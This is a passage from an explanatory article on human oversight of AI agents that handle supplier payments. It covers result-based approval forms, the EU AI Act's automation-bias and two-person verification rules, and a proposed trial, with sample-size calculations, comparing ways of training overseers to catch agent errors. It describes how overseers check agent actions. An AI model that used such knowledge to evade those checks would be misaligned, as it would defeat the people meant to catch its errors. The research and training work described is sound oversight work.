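An approval form can make it harder to tick off a step without doing it by asking for the step's result. The overseer enters the number called and the account that the supplier gave, instead of ticking "supplier called". Software can then compare that account with the one on the payment, in case the overseer looks at both and misses a difference. An overseer could still copy the phone number from the invoice without calling, so the company needs to compare some entries with phone records.

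### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act includes some of these ideas but leaves the details of training to companies. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must design and supply them so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

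The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as National Law Review reports. This group covers listed uses such as remote biometric identification, employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated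 in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028.

An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk list, so many companies will have to set their own standard. Even for listed uses, awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because the students in both spacecraft experiments had heard that the aid could fail and many still followed its wrong advice. The two-person rule would also be less effective if the second person were primed, but the requirement to verify separately should prevent that.

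### A trial of cues, procedures and both

None of the training experiments described above directly compared teaching cues with teaching procedures. A trial could randomly assign people who do this kind of work to one of three courses of equal length. One would teach signs of error in agents' output, another would teach a set of checks, and the third would split the time between the two. All three groups would first receive the same lessons on the subject. After the courses, they would review 20 agent actions in realistic software, with a supplier file to consult and a phone line answered by an actor.

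Suppose each person meets one seeded error, and the researchers want to tell a detection rate of 40 per cent from one of 55 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.40, *p*₂ = 0.55 and their average *p̄* = 0.475, this gives about 173 people per group, or 519 in total. Comparing each pair of the three groups takes three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. A standard correction for this increases the number to about 231 per group.

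Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. If procedures alone led to 55 per cent detection and procedures and cues together led to 60 per cent, the researchers would need over 1,500 people per group even without the correction. A trial with a few hundred people could show that one kind of teaching is much better, but it probably couldn't show whether adding cues to procedures helps slightly.

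The study would need fewer people if each one reviewed several errors. Someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next, so four errors per person don't provide four times as much information as one. If the correlation between errors were 0.2, they would provide 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5 times as much, and about 70 people per group would be enough for the original comparison. But 4 errors in 20 actions is unrealistically many, so each person would have to review many more good actions to keep errors rare.

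The choice of errors in a test could determine whether training in procedures or in cues appears to work better. Procedures would have an advantage if every error looked just like correct work, and cues would if every error were obvious. The researchers should plant both kinds, along with some errors that the taught procedure doesn't cover, and report the results for each separately. They should also count how often overseers wrongly flag good actions.

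They would also need to log participants' calls and the files they opened. If the procedure group missed many errors, the log would show whether the checks had failed or people had skipped them, which the Ontario study couldn't show. The main comparison should still include everyone assigned to each course. People who follow all the steps may be more careful to begin with, so counting only them could make the procedure look more effective than it is.

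A second test three months later should use a new model whose errors lack some of the signs that the cue group learned. If the cue group led in the first test but fell behind in the second, its advantage would have depended on the kinds of errors the old model made. If it kept its lead, the signs probably came from the work itself and would be worth teaching again.
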